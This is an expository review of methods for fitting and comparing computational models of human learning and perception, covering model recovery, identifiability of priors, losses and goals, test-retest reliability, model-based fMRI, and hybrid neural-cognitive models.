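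Better estimates can change a conclusion about a clinical group. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* reports a lower learning rate in patients with schizophrenia. Earlier models of the same data did not show this because they were fitted only to choices. The joint model, fitted to both choices and reaction times, also accurately predicted performance in a later test phase that was not used in the fit, while the choice-only model predicted too many correct answers. This is good evidence that the reaction times added information.

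Using response times also requires another model, which can be wrong. Miletić, Boag and colleagues, in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*, show that the most common combination of reinforcement learning and drift-diffusion consistently misses important features of response times during learning. Fitting it may then distort the learning rate to compensate for the poor account of timing. Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues (2024), in *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times*, instead model an agent that reaches a decision by repeatedly sampling possible plans. The time it needs follows from the planning process itself, so the researcher does not have to attach a separate timing model.

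### Recovering the right model

Model recovery applies the same idea to comparisons between agents. The researcher simulates data from every candidate, fits all the candidates to each dataset, and records which one wins. The results form a confusion matrix, with a row for each agent that generated data and a column for each agent that won. Perfect recovery puts 100% in every cell on the diagonal. Here is an invented example with a full agent and a simpler version of it:

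| Data simulated from | Full agent wins | Simpler agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 40% | 60% |
| Simpler agent | 5% | 95% |

A researcher with real data knows which agent won and wants to infer which one produced the data, so the columns matter more than the rows. If both agents were equally plausible beforehand, a win for the full agent makes it 89% likely to be the right one (40 of 45). Although the simpler agent is recovered almost perfectly from its own simulated data, a win for it makes it only 61% likely to be the right one, up from 50%.

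Garrido-Pérez and colleagues faced a similar situation. Their full agent revises its beliefs about payouts in three ways: it forgets about options it has tried, forgets about options it has not tried, and responds more strongly to surprising outcomes. Each of three simpler variants lacks one of these. When the full agent generated the data in the recovery test, the comparison often selected the variant that doesn't forget tried options or the one without the stronger response to surprise. Reaction times improved the parameter estimates but did little to reduce these errors. The comparison always correctly identified data from a reinforcement learning agent.

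The results for the 23 real participants depended on whether the models were scored by BIC or AIC. BIC favoured the two variants that had been confused with the full agent, with protected exceedance probabilities of 0.63 and 0.29, while AIC favoured the full agent, with a probability of 0.97. The researchers chose the full agent because the comparison often fails to identify it even when it generated the data. That is a reason not to reject the full agent, but weak evidence for choosing it, because data from a simpler variant could produce the same BIC result. The researchers sensibly repeated their analysis for the two variants. The data support active inference over the tested reinforcement learning model much more strongly than they support any particular learning mechanism.

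In Ostwald and colleagues' simulations, model recovery was good until the presses became too noisy. In the button task, the comparison reliably identified the Bayesian learner at τ below 0.4 and the Rescorla-Wagner learner for most settings in that range. Above 0.4, it favoured the random-pressing model. The BIC penalty largely explains this limit. Over 300 trials, the Bayesian learner's expected advantage over random pressing is about 6 log units at τ = 0.4 but only 2.4 at τ = 0.44, which is less than the penalty of 2.85 for its one parameter. The limit was slightly lower for the contrast agents, at about τ = 0.35, and the comparison also tended to miss a small sensory bias when sensory noise was high.

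Across both tasks, every participant whom one of these agents fitted best had a fitted τ of 0.25 or less, so these failures do not cast doubt on the main results. But each test pooled about 60 simulated participants with identical parameters, and it is easier to find the right model for such a group than for one person. The claim that 44 people were Bayesian learners and 16 were not depends on classifying individuals, which these tests check less reliably.

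A confusion matrix can also reveal a fault in the analysis. Poschl (2025), in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, simulated three active inference agents that differ in how decisively they act. The first is always equally decisive, the second becomes less decisive when it is unsure which option is better, and the third switches between two sets of preferences and decisiveness as the situation changes. Poschl scored them with a version of AIC in which lower is better, and averaged over five simulated runs:

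| Data simulated from | Constant (1 parameter) | Uncertainty-based (2) | Switching (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.0 | 17.1 | 52.9 |
| Uncertainty-based | 10.1 | 17.4 | 51.7 |
| Switching | 180.7 | 161.7 | 72.8 |

The switching agent is easy to recognise, but the constant agent scores better than the uncertainty-based agent on data that the uncertainty-based agent generated. The penalty for the extra parameter accounts for only 2 of the 7.3 points between them. The rest comes from the uncertainty-based agent's worse predictions of choices left out of the fit. This is odd, because with the right parameter values the agent that generated the data should, on average, predict new choices at least as well as any rival. Estimating one extra parameter from 320 trials should worsen its predictions very little. The simulation or the parameter search is therefore probably at fault. For example,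 the initial search covered decisiveness values up to 16 for the constant agent but only up to 8 for the uncertainty-based one.

### Predictive checks

The agent that wins a comparison may still describe people badly, since all the candidates may be poor. In a predictive check, the researcher simulates the experiment with each person's fitted parameters and compares the simulated behaviour with the real behaviour. The check should include features of the data that matter to the theory, such as how quickly people learn or how often they switch after a loss.

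In this check, the agent has to play by itself, using its own past choices instead of the person's. For example, if an agent that always repeats the last press receives the person's actual history, its predictions follow the person's learning curve one trial late and look accurate. When it plays alone, it picks a button at random and stays with it, so its accuracy averages 50% across runs throughout the block.

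In the contrast task, the group's simulated curve was almost indistinguishable from its real one. In the button task, the simulation revealed the misfit mentioned earlier, in which the agent made too many good choices at the start of a block and too few later on. This difference is easy to overlook because the average simulated curve still lay within the error bounds of the data. A few people favoured the worse button early on, and about three others switched between the buttons more in the first five to ten trials than a Bayesian learner would. Ostwald and colleagues suggest that those who favoured the worse button may have wanted to reduce their uncertainty before settling on one, but acknowledge that the choices do not establish this. A next step would be to add an agent that explores in this way to the comparison.

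The same simulations offer a check on the group result in the contrast task. The researchers generated 100 artificial groups in which about half the people had a sensory bias and half did not, matching the split in their fits. On average, the two agents had about equal protected exceedance probabilities in these groups, compared with 0.84 and 0.16 in the real data. This difference is another reason to treat the 0.84 cautiously.

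Garrido-Pérez and colleagues' agent also failed a predictive check, reproducing reaction times for the second choice in each trial but not for the first. They attribute this to the task's design and propose changing it. They may be right, but the data would show the same mismatch if the agent's account of how people make the first choice were wrong.

### What good recovery leaves open

All recovery tests assume that one of the candidates generated the data. Ostwald and colleagues show by simulation that they can tell a Bayesian learner from a Rescorla-Wagner learner. The simulations don't show what happens with someone who tends to repeat earlier presses whatever the outcome, because the candidates included no such agent.

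Poschl did include data from outside the set. Two of the simulated sources were simple reinforcement learners, unlike any of the three active inference agents. The comparison still produced a winner each time, with scores of 224.5 and 223.0. Picking at random among the four actions would have scored 221.8, so the winners were no better than guessing. Including a random-choice model among the candidates, as Ostwald and colleagues do, reveals this kind of failure.

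A wrong model that fits better than chance is more dangerous, because its parameter estimates can be precise but misleading. For instance, when simulated learners have a realistic tendency to repeat recent choices, a model without that tendency underestimates their learning rates by about half and can double the estimate of their sensitivity to value. Two people who learn equally fast would then seem to learn at different rates if one repeated choices more than the other. A standard recovery test would not reveal this error, because it simulates data from the same incomplete model that it fits. To detect it, the researcher has to simulate data from one model and fit a different one.

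Occasional stray choices are also worth simulating, because they can bias estimates that rely on the log-likelihood (Guo, 2025). Guo uses parameter recovery to compare the log-likelihood with three measures of fit that are less sensitive to outliers.

Recovery also can't show whether a parameter is a stable characteristic of a person. Checking that requires people to do the task again. When 69 people repeated a two-option learning task after five weeks, the reliability of their fitted parameters ranged from 0.02 to 0.52, depending on the parameter, the model and the fitting method. A reliability of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people. In a task where the better option changed from time to time, the range for 47 people was 0.01 to 0.71. Personality scores from the same people had reliabilities of 0.67 to 0.93.

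Poor recovery accounts for part of this. If true and estimated values correlate at 0.70 in each session, and the errors are independent, two sets of estimates can correlate at only about 0.49 even if nobody changes. But simulated participants with fixed parameters were more consistent than the real ones, so people's learning seems to have changed between sessions. They may have been in a different mood or switched strategies. A study of 453 people over six weeks found the same instability mainly in learning rates, while sensitivity to value and the tendency to repeat choices were more stable.

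A reliability of 0.4 means that a researcher looking for a true correlation of 0.3 needs about 215 people instead of 85. Asking people for more informative responses can improve reliability. In a task where people state a prediction on every trial, researchers can calculate the learning rate directly from how much the prediction changes, and reliabilities in that task were between 0.74 and 0.82.

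Even a reliable parameter may not measure the same thing in another task. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Eckstein and colleagues had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the second, they looked for gold in one of two boxes, and the right box changed without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate. The average learning rates after good outcomes were 0.22, 0.77 and 0.07, respectively. The rates differed more between tasks than between people within a task.

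Age trends could even reverse between tasks. The learning rate after bad outcomes was lowest at about 13 to 15 years in the box task, but in the picture task it rose steadily into early adulthood. A bad outcome in the picture task always means the answer was wrong, so learning from it quickly helps. In the box task, the right box is empty a quarter of the time, so reacting strongly to one empty box is a mistake. A study that used only one of these tasks could have reported its trend as a fact about adolescence.

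Eckstein and colleagues checked whether poor estimation alone could explain this by simulating agents that kept the same parameters in all three tasks and analysing them in the same way. The agents' parameters matched across tasks much better than people's did. In people, choice noise and the learning rate after good outcomes carried over to some extent between the more similar tasks, but the learning rate after bad outcomes did not.

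Some of the differences may come from describing a flexible learner with a single number. In the button task, the Bayesian learner's rate falls from 1/3 to 1/31 over a block of 30 trials. A constant rate fitted to its choices would probably be lower if the blocks were longer, even though the learner would be the same.

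## When different agents predict the same behaviour

Recovery tests reveal many weaknesses in an experiment, but mathematical analysis can sometimes show in advance that it won't distinguish two agents. This happens when both agents assign the same probability to each possible set of choices. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) points out that this structural non-identifiability depends on the candidate models and on what the experimenter varies, not on the size of the dataset. A different experiment may therefore distinguish the agents when a longer version of the same one can't.

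Someone who only wants to predict the next choice in the same task can ignore the problem. It becomes serious when researchers interpret parts of the agent as a person's expectations, goals or sensory precision, or want to predict what the person would do under new conditions.

### Expectations and losses

Suppose someone judging which of two patches has the higher contrast answers "right" unless the evidence favours the left by more than 4 to 1. They may expect the right-hand patch to be stronger on 80% of trials. Or they may think both sides equally likely, but mind missing a stronger patch on the right four times as much as missing one on the left. A Bayesian agent answers "right" when

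prior(R) × likelihood(R) × loss(R) > prior(L) × likelihood(L) × loss(L).

The likelihood here is the probability of the sensory evidence if that side is correct, and loss(R) is the penalty for answering "left" when the right is correct. The answer depends only on the products, so a prior of 4 to 1 with equal losses gives the same answers as an even prior with losses of 4 to 1. *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) calls such pairs metamers, a term from colour vision for physically different lights that look the same.

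Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (2014), state the problem in general. Given a sensory measurement x, a Bayesian observer gives the estimate ŝ that minimises

∫ likelihood(x | s) × prior(s) × loss(s, ŝ) ds,

where s is the true stimulus. Multiply the prior by any positive function of s, the likelihood by a second and the loss by a third. If the product of the three functions is constant, the best estimate stays the same for every x. Researchers avoid this in practice by restricting the components. They may derive the likelihood from a model of sensory noise, assume that people adopt the losses set by the task's rewards, or measure one component in a separate experiment.

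A person's choices are also weak evidence of how confident they are. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares people with ChatGPT, shows that a continuum of non-Bayesian beliefs leads to the optimal decision rule. If the losses from either error are equal, someone who should be 90% sure of an option but is only 60% sure still chooses it. Adding decision noise to the model makes the beliefs identifiable in principle, but a Bayesian who makes many random errors can still be hard to tell from a non-Bayesian who makes few. The reward for a correct answer and the amount of decision noise appear in the model only as a ratio, so doubling both does not change the predicted choices. In two of the experiments, people reported probabilities instead of making choices, which gives more direct evidence about their beliefs.

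### When the components are identifiable

In *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion for tasks in which people report a value on a continuous scale, such as the orientation of a bar. They prove that the prior, the loss and the encoding (how precisely the senses distinguish values on each part of the scale) are usually all identifiable if the experiment includes at least two levels of sensory noise.

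The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Acerbi and colleagues allow any prior, likelihood and loss, and the observer may be wrong about their own sensory noise. Hahn and colleagues assume that the observer knows how noisy the senses are, and that the loss is the size of the error raised to some power p, with the same p for every stimulus. This rules out losses of 4 to 1, so their theorem doesn't apply to the two patches. The theorem also requires the sensory noise to be Gaussian and small, and the prior and encoding to be smooth and stay the same when the noise changes.

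Even under these assumptions, one level of small noise is not enough. It identifies the encoding, but an observer with prior q₁ and power p₁ then behaves like an observer with power p₂ and prior

q₂(s) ∝ q₁(s) × J(s)^((p₂ − p₁)/4),

where J is the Fisher information, a measure of sensory precision at each stimulus. People distinguish orientations more precisely near vertical and horizontal than near the diagonals. If J is four times as high there, an observer with a flat prior and squared error (p = 2) gives the same responses as one with p = 4 who expects vertical and horizontal bars twice as strongly as diagonal ones. A researcher who simply assumes squared error could therefore get the person's expectations wrong without any sign of it in the fit. Where J is the same for all stimuli, the extra factor is constant, so the prior is identifiable even though the loss is not.

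A second noise level helps to tell the two observers apart because their biases usually change differently as noise increases. Hahn and colleagues tested this on published data from people who saw striped patches for between 20 milliseconds and one second and then reproduced their orientation. With 2,000 trials at a single exposure time, the fits for the best and worst values of the power p generally differed by less than 5 log units. With 2,000 trials split between two exposure times, the difference could exceed 20 if sensory precision differed a lot between them. All 9,936 trials together favoured a high power, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior. In simulations, increasing the number of noise levels from one to four seemed to help more than doubling the number of trials did.

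There are exceptions, which Hahn and colleagues describe as having zero volume in the space of models. A model drawn at random would almost never be one of them, but researchers don't choose models at random. One exception, which researchers often use for durations, distances and other magnitudes, combines a lognormal prior with Weber's law, under which sensory noise grows in proportion to the stimulus. In data from people reproducing time intervals, every loss function fitted about equally well, and adding noise levels in a simulation did not help distinguish them. Simulated observers who had first adapted to a prior with two peaks did reveal their loss function, but nobody has yet tried this with people.

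### One set of responses, two observers

The benefit of a second noise level is easy to calculate when everything is Gaussian. Suppose two observers estimate lengths. Each one's average response is a weighted mean of the true length and the length they expect, and the weight on the true length is

w = prior variance / (prior variance + sensory variance).

The variance of the responses is w² times the sensory variance, plus any noise in making the response.

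| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of prior | 2 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of sensory noise | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of response noise | 1.92 | 0 |
| Weight on the true length | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance of responses | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Weight after sensory noise doubles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance after sensory noise doubles | 2.92 | 4.00 |

Observer A senses length precisely, expects a narrow range of lengths and has some motor noise in its responses. Observer B senses length imprecisely, expects a wide range and has no motor noise. If both expect the same average length, their responses have the same distribution for every stimulus, so collecting more trials cannot distinguish them. Doubling the sensory noise makes their predictions differ. If the responses then come from A, each trial raises A's log-likelihood relative to B's by about 0.022 on average, so about 225 trials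 give a difference of five.

The researcher doesn't need to know that the noise doubled, because its size relative to the prior can be calculated from the weights. In this example, the response variance rises by 0.09 times the prior variance, or 0.36 for A and 1.44 for B. The calculation assumes that the prior and the response noise stay the same. If blurry stimuli also made people respond less carefully, the researcher would wrongly attribute some of the added variance to a wider prior.

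Straub and colleagues had to fix the sensory noise when they tested their method because the responses depended on the ratio of the prior's width to the noise, and hardly at all on the size of either. Priors and costs were also hard to tell apart in their simulations. Someone who throws short may expect targets to be close, or may dislike overshooting more than undershooting. Fixing either the prior or the cost at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

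In another simulation, where throwing further took more effort, 45 trials at each of two noise levels separated the prior from the cost of effort better than 90 trials at either level alone. This model has a lognormal prior and sensory noise that follows Weber's law, so it is one of Hahn and colleagues' exceptions. The second noise level still helped because Straub and colleagues assumed squared error and estimated only the weight given to effort. When they analysed one person's attempts to reproduce a force, the estimated prior mean depended heavily on the cost function they assumed.

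### Learners with no fixed scale

The same difficulty affects agents that learn from rewards. The Kalman filter suits tasks in which the average payout of each option drifts over time. It keeps an estimate of each option's payout and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. After a reward, it moves the estimate by a fraction k of the prediction error:

k = (v + d) / (v + d + n).

Here v is the current uncertainty, d is the variance of the drift from trial to trial, and n is the variance of the rewards around their average. The filter is therefore a Rescorla-Wagner learner whose learning rate rises with uncertainty.

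Speekenbrink (2019), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Bayesian bandit models*, shows that whether choices reveal these variances depends on the choice rule. Suppose one learner has v + d = 4 and n = 4, so its learning rate k is 4/8, or 0.5. A second learner, whose variances are all four times as large, has a k of 16/32, which is also 0.5. The remaining uncertainty, (1 − k)(v + d), is 2 for the first learner and 8 for the second. Because the ratio is still four, all later learning rates match too, and both learners have the same estimates on every trial.

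A softmax rule uses only these estimates, so the scale of the variances can't be inferred from the choices. The same is true of an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, even though it adds a bonus for uncertain options. The bonus is a free parameter β times the standard deviation √(v + d). The second learner's standard deviations are twice as large, so halving β gives exactly the same bonus.

Thompson sampling does reveal the scale. The agent draws a random value from its belief about each option and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose one option's estimate is higher by 2. If both beliefs have a variance of 2, the agent picks that option with a probability of 84%. If both have a variance of 8, the probability falls to 69%.

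Thompson sampling makes the variances identifiable because it has no free parameter that could offset a change in their scale. Adding a parameter that lets people sample more or less widely than their beliefs justify would make them unidentifiable again. The stricter rule is useful if people follow it, but identifiability is not evidence that they do.

With softmax or UCB, researchers have to fix one variance and can interpret the others only relative to it. Speekenbrink warns that this affects comparisons between people. If two people start out equally uncertain but one thinks the rewards are noisier, fixing the noise variance at the same value for both makes the one who expects more noise appear more certain at the start. More trials can't correct this, although they would eventually separate a learning rate from choice noise.

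Drift-diffusion models have the same problem. Nunez, Schubert and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models of decision-making with identifiable parameters*, argue that people probably differ in the noise with which they accumulate evidence. Researchers can't estimate this noise, the speed of accumulation and the distance between the boundaries (a measure of caution) all at once from behaviour alone, so they usually fix the noise at the same value for everyone. If one person has twice the noise of another but the same speed and caution, their estimated speed and caution will be half as large, and they will seem less able and more impulsive.

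### Inferring what someone wants

Goals are harder to infer than sensory noise, because nearly any behaviour can serve some goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes the behaviour as the output of a planner, which turns goals, knowledge and limitations into actions. The paper cites a "no free lunch" result that researchers can learn nothing useful about these inputs from behaviour unless they assume something about the inputs or the planner.

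Suppose someone presses the worse of two buttons throughout a block of trials. They may want points but be wrong about which button earns more. They may want to lose and plan well to do so. They may want points but always pick the option they value least, which leads to the same presses as wanting to lose, because minimising a reward is the same as maximising its negative. Or they may have no goal and press from habit. All four accounts give the recorded presses the same probability. Preferring the simplest account doesn't identify the person's goal, because "always press this button" is simpler than any explanation that mentions a goal.

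Much of the literature on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a perfect planner, but even then many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every outcome is equally good, any behaviour is optimal. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and neither do some changes to individual rewards. Suppose someone's walk always begins and ends at home. If they gain a point for entering a café and lose a point for leaving it, the total for every route stays the same. A person who plans the whole walk will choose the same route with or without these points, so we can't tell from the route whether they enjoy arriving at the café and dislike leaving. A person who looks only one step ahead would enter the café to get the point, so the same reward predicts different behaviour depending on how the person plans.

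Assuming a noisy planner gives the researcher more to work with. Under a softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing option r over option s is

ln [P(r) / P(s)] = α × (expected utility of r − expected utility of s),

where α is the person's sensitivity to value. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies such a model to language models, uses this equation to prove that α is identifiable when the expected utilities are known and at least two options differ. Conversely, if α is known, the equation gives the difference in utility. If both are unknown, log-odds of 2 could mean a sensitivity of 1 and a difference of 2, or a sensitivity of 4 and a difference of 0.5. Mistakes then show how strongly someone prefers an option only if the researcher has assumed how mistakes depend on value. Expected utilities also combine beliefs with utilities for outcomes,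 and the paper's recovery tests found that choices between uncertain options gave only weak information about either.

As a compromise, Jarrett and colleagues propose fixing some of the planner's inputs and estimating the rest. For example, a researcher could assume what a doctor wants for patients and estimate how optimistic the doctor's beliefs are, or how flexibly the doctor decides. This is sensible if independent evidence supports the fixed inputs. Otherwise, a second researcher could fix the beliefs, estimate the goals, and describe the same doctor as cautious instead of pessimistic.

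### The claim that active inference covers other agents

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) claim in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies their assumptions behaves exactly like some active inference agent. If so, we would learn little from finding that active inference in general fits behaviour well, because some active inference agent would fit as well as any of these reinforcement learning agents.

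They assume that the agent and its environment form a random process with a countable number of possible histories. They also assume that a sufficiently detailed history of the environment determines everything the agent observes and does. They justify this by noting that people are large enough for classical mechanics to apply. Under these assumptions, they show that the negative log-probability of a course of action a equals its expected free energy:

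−ln P(a | h) = E[ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h)].

P(s, o | h) is interpreted as the agent's preferences, where h is the agent's past, s is the history of the environment and o is what the agent observes.

In the derivation, however, that distribution is the probability of what will happen, averaged over the actions the agent is likely to take. The agent's preferences are therefore whatever its behaviour tends to bring about. Suppose someone presses the right-hand button 90% of the time, and each button lights its own lamp. The "preference" for the right-hand lamp is then 0.9. The expected free energy of pressing the right-hand button is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, which converts back to a probability of 0.9. Someone who presses that button 10% of the time fits active inference equally well, with a "preference" of 0.1 for the right-hand lamp.

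The claim that people minimise expected free energy is therefore a way of redescribing behaviour. Da Costa and colleagues suggest using it to uncover and compare the assumptions of more specific models, which seems reasonable. But redescribing behaviour this way isn't evidence that the claim is true. Only a specific active inference agent, whose preferences the researcher limited before seeing people's choices, can fail to fit those choices.

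Da Costa and colleagues' own simulation shows that reward-seeking agents can also behave like active inference agents. Their maze resembles that of Nehrer and colleagues, but one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000. The active inference agent visits the cue first, while an agent that maximises only the expected reward of its next step has no reason to. If the researcher charges $1 for staying at the starting point and raises the loss to $1,001, the cue becomes the best first step, and the two agents behave identically.

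They object that such adjustments are arbitrary, because a loss of $1,005 would work equally well here but might lead to different behaviour in a more complex task. This is a good reason to test both agents in more complex tasks, but the objection applies equally to preferences in active inference, which modellers also have to choose.

### Fixing part of the model

Most remedies add information from outside the original choices, such as a separate measurement of noise. Acerbi and colleagues simulated people reproducing short time intervals, with 500 trials in each of two duration ranges, and tried to recover their priors. The estimated priors were too narrow, mainly because the analysis did not correctly separate sensory noise from motor noise. Using all 1,000 trials on one range helped only slightly. Measuring the motor noise in advance largely solved the problem, and this design had a 79%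 chance of recovering the prior better than the three alternatives shown with it.

Hahn and colleagues prove that motor noise does not prevent a model from being identified if the noise is the same size for all stimuli and there are enough trials. In the interval task, sensory and motor noise both grow with the duration, so they are hard to tell apart. The simulated task also resembles the exceptions to the theorem, because its encoding follows Weber's law. Acerbi and colleagues got much better results in a simulated speed task, perhaps partly because it included two contrast levels and therefore two levels of sensory noise. Measuring noise in a separate task has its own risk, because people's noise may change between tasks, as their learning rates do.

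Another remedy is to impose the rewards and assume that people adopt them. This can fail even when people do adopt them. When Acerbi and colleagues simulated feedback that made observers care mostly about near-perfect answers, the recovered priors became considerably worse. The analysis could barely estimate how narrow the loss was, and this error affected its estimate of the prior. People may also care about things other than the reward, as the participants who favoured the worse button early on may have.

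Changing the conditions tests whether a person's prior and losses are separate. Suppose the experimenter makes the penalty for missing a stronger patch on the left four times the penalty for missing one on the right. If people adopt the new losses and keep their priors, the person with a prior of 4 to 1 will answer "right" whenever the evidence favours the right at all. The person with an even prior will do so only when the evidence favours the right by more than 4 to 1. Their answers were identical before the change, but now differ whenever the evidence favours the right by less than 4 to 1.

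Someone who had learned only by trial and error how much evidence to require would at first keep requiring the same amount after conditions changed. The trials immediately after the change are therefore the most informative, because the person has not yet learned a new habit from feedback. There are few of these trials, so the experimenter needs many people or many changes.

### What brain recordings can add

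Neural data could separate agents that make the same choices, and Nunez and colleagues use them this way. In their simulations, an electroencephalography (EEG) measure that reflects one drift-diffusion parameter made it possible to estimate all three. The method assumes that researchers know which parameter the brain signal reflects. It still worked to some extent when this assumption was partly wrong, but Nunez and colleagues warn of important caveats.

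Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has been less useful for choosing between similar learners. In model-based fMRI, researchers fit an agent to someone's choices, calculate its prediction error on each trial and look for brain areas whose activity follows it. Wilson and Niv (2015) show in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* that if the learning rate is wrong, the estimated strength of the brain response is scaled down by the correlation between the true and calculated prediction errors, once the signals are on the same scale.

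Learners with different learning rates usually have highly correlated prediction errors, because each error consists largely of the reward itself. When payouts come from a fixed distribution, Wilson and Niv's formulas give a correlation of 0.96 for rates of 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.79 even for rates of 0.1 and 0.9. They found the same insensitivity to learning rate in two existing fMRI datasets with 16 people each.

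Researchers therefore don't need an accurate learning rate to find where the brain represents prediction errors, but the same result makes fMRI a poor way to determine which learning rate is right. Niv argued earlier that neural evidence can distinguish between models with similar behaviour. This still holds in principle, but the models' internal signals must differ clearly, and those of two similar learners often don't.

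Wrong learning rates can still mislead researchers when they compare groups. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy volunteers with a rate of 0.4. Both groups had the same neural response to prediction errors. When the analysis used a rate of 0.3 for everyone, the patients' response appeared 0.68 standard deviations weaker. An analysis that separated the reward from the expected reward produced a false difference of 1.96 standard deviations in the response to the expected reward.

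Fitting each person's learning rate avoids this error if the choices contain enough information to estimate it, but it doesn't help if the model leaves something out. Katahira and Toyama also simulated groups that differed in how quickly they forgot the values of options. A model without forgetting again produced a false difference in brain responses, even with individually fitted parameters. A mistake in the behavioural model can therefore lead to a false claim about the brain.

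### Testing for Bayes' rule itself

Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), propose a way to test whether people follow Bayes' rule step by step or merely give answers that agree with it. Their hypothesis is that people's mental algorithms explicitly apply the rule. For a given task, researchers would compare models that contain the rule with models that don't. The hypothesis would gain support if the best-fitting model contained the rule and lose support otherwise. A model can contain the rule and still use a wrong prior or wrong rewards. Several algorithms that approximate Bayesian answers, including some based on sampling, would count as non-Bayesian.

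They suggest a task in which people judge whether a striped patch tilts left or right, with four priors, four reward schemes and four contrast levels. Combining these gives 64 conditions. A Bayesian agent has to adjust to all of them in a coordinated way. Suppose the sensory evidence averages +μ for a right tilt and −μ for a left tilt, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. If K is the prior odds of a right tilt multiplied by the ratio of the losses, the agent answers "right" when the evidence exceeds

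−ln K / (2μ).

With μ = 1 and a prior of 4 to 1, this threshold is −0.69. Either adding losses of 4 to 1 or halving μ moves it to −1.39. A person who shifts their threshold by the same amount at every contrast when "right" is more likely would not fit this pattern.

Testing many conditions makes it harder for a wrong model to fit by accident, but it can't separate every pair of algorithms. An agent that stored the threshold formula and applied it without calculating a probability would give the same answers as the Bayesian agent in all 64 conditions. Xue and Rahnev accept that when models have identical outputs, we can't tell which is right until further data distinguish them. More choice data will never distinguish some pairs, such as the Bayesian learner and the Rescorla-Wagner learner with a shrinking rate in the button task.

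The test also depends on which models the researcher includes. Someone who applies Bayes' rule but wrongly believes that the contrast never changes would use the same threshold at every contrast level. This person still fits the hypothesis, which allows mistaken assumptions, but a researcher who left a model of such a person out of the comparison might count them as non-Bayesian.

Xue and Rahnev think confidence judgements are a promising place to start, because people who report their confidence are often reporting something like a probability. The main rival explanation is that people base their confidence on the strength of the sensory evidence, without working out how probable it makes each answer. Xue and Rahnev cite several comparisons that favoured this explanation, including some of their own, but call the findings preliminary. They add that if the explicit-Bayes hypothesis repeatedly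 failed, Bayesian models could still describe the problem people solve, but the failures would show that a good fit for such a model is a poor guide to how people solve it.

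## Neural networks and language models trained to predict human choices

Comparing hand-written agents can only rank the agents that somebody thought of. Researchers can instead train a flexible model, with few assumptions about how people decide, on the recorded choices and test it on choices left out of the training. If it predicts those choices clearly better than the best hand-written agent, people's choices contain structure that the agent misses.

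Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, use such models to estimate the "noise ceiling", the best possible prediction given that people choose partly at random. They cite a 2023 study by Kuperwajs and colleagues, who trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues modelled. The networks exposed systematic failures in a model of how players search through future moves, which the raw data alone had not revealed.

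A trained network's accuracy is only a lower bound on how predictable behaviour is. More data or a better network might improve the predictions, so the estimated ceiling on accuracy can rise.

### Replacing an agent's parts one at a time

When a neural network predicts human choices better than an agent model does, the gap does not show what the agent model lacks. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing part by turning a hand-written learning model into a neural network step by step. Their 862 participants made about 618,000 choices among four options. Each option gave 1 to 100 points, and its reward drifted independently of the others over blocks of 150 trials. The researchers trained every model on 80% of the participants, used 10% to choose settings such as network size, and tested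 the models on the remaining 10%.

The best hand-written learner had six parameters. It updated the value of the chosen option with a Rescorla-Wagner rule, let the values of the other options decay, and had a separate tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. Its competitor was a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers from trial to trial as its memory and can combine past choices and rewards in almost any way. Three hybrids lay between them:

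| Model | What sets the value of the chosen option | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written learner | Reward and the option's old value, in a fixed equation | 60.6% |
| Learned rule | Reward and the option's old value, in any combination | 60.8% |
| Learned rule with context | The same, plus the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Learned rule with memory | Reward and a flexible memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |
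| Unrestricted network | Anything in the history | 68.3% |

Chance performance is 25%. The second row is the most informative because it covers every learner that updates a value from the old value and the latest reward, whatever the equation. The network could learn any such rule, but it learned one close to the usual linear update and predicted no better. The learner's predictions are therefore limited by the information it stores, and changing its equation won't improve them.

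In the model with memory, the value of an option depends on the reward it just gave and the state of the memory, but not on the option's previous value, so the model computes no prediction error. The main component of the memory controls how strongly values respond to reward. It also correlated with people's response times, which Eckstein and colleagues had not used in training.

The models then played the task by themselves, as in the predictive checks described earlier. Suppose one option paid 40 and then 60 points, while another paid 80 and then 60. A Rescorla-Wagner learner that starts at 50 with a learning rate of 0.5 values the first at 52.5 and the second at 62.5, so it prefers the second. People preferred the first, and were more likely to repeat a choice whose reward had just risen. They also tended to alternate between long runs on one option and quick cycles through all four. The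 model with memory reproduced both patterns, though it cycled through the options slightly less often than people did.

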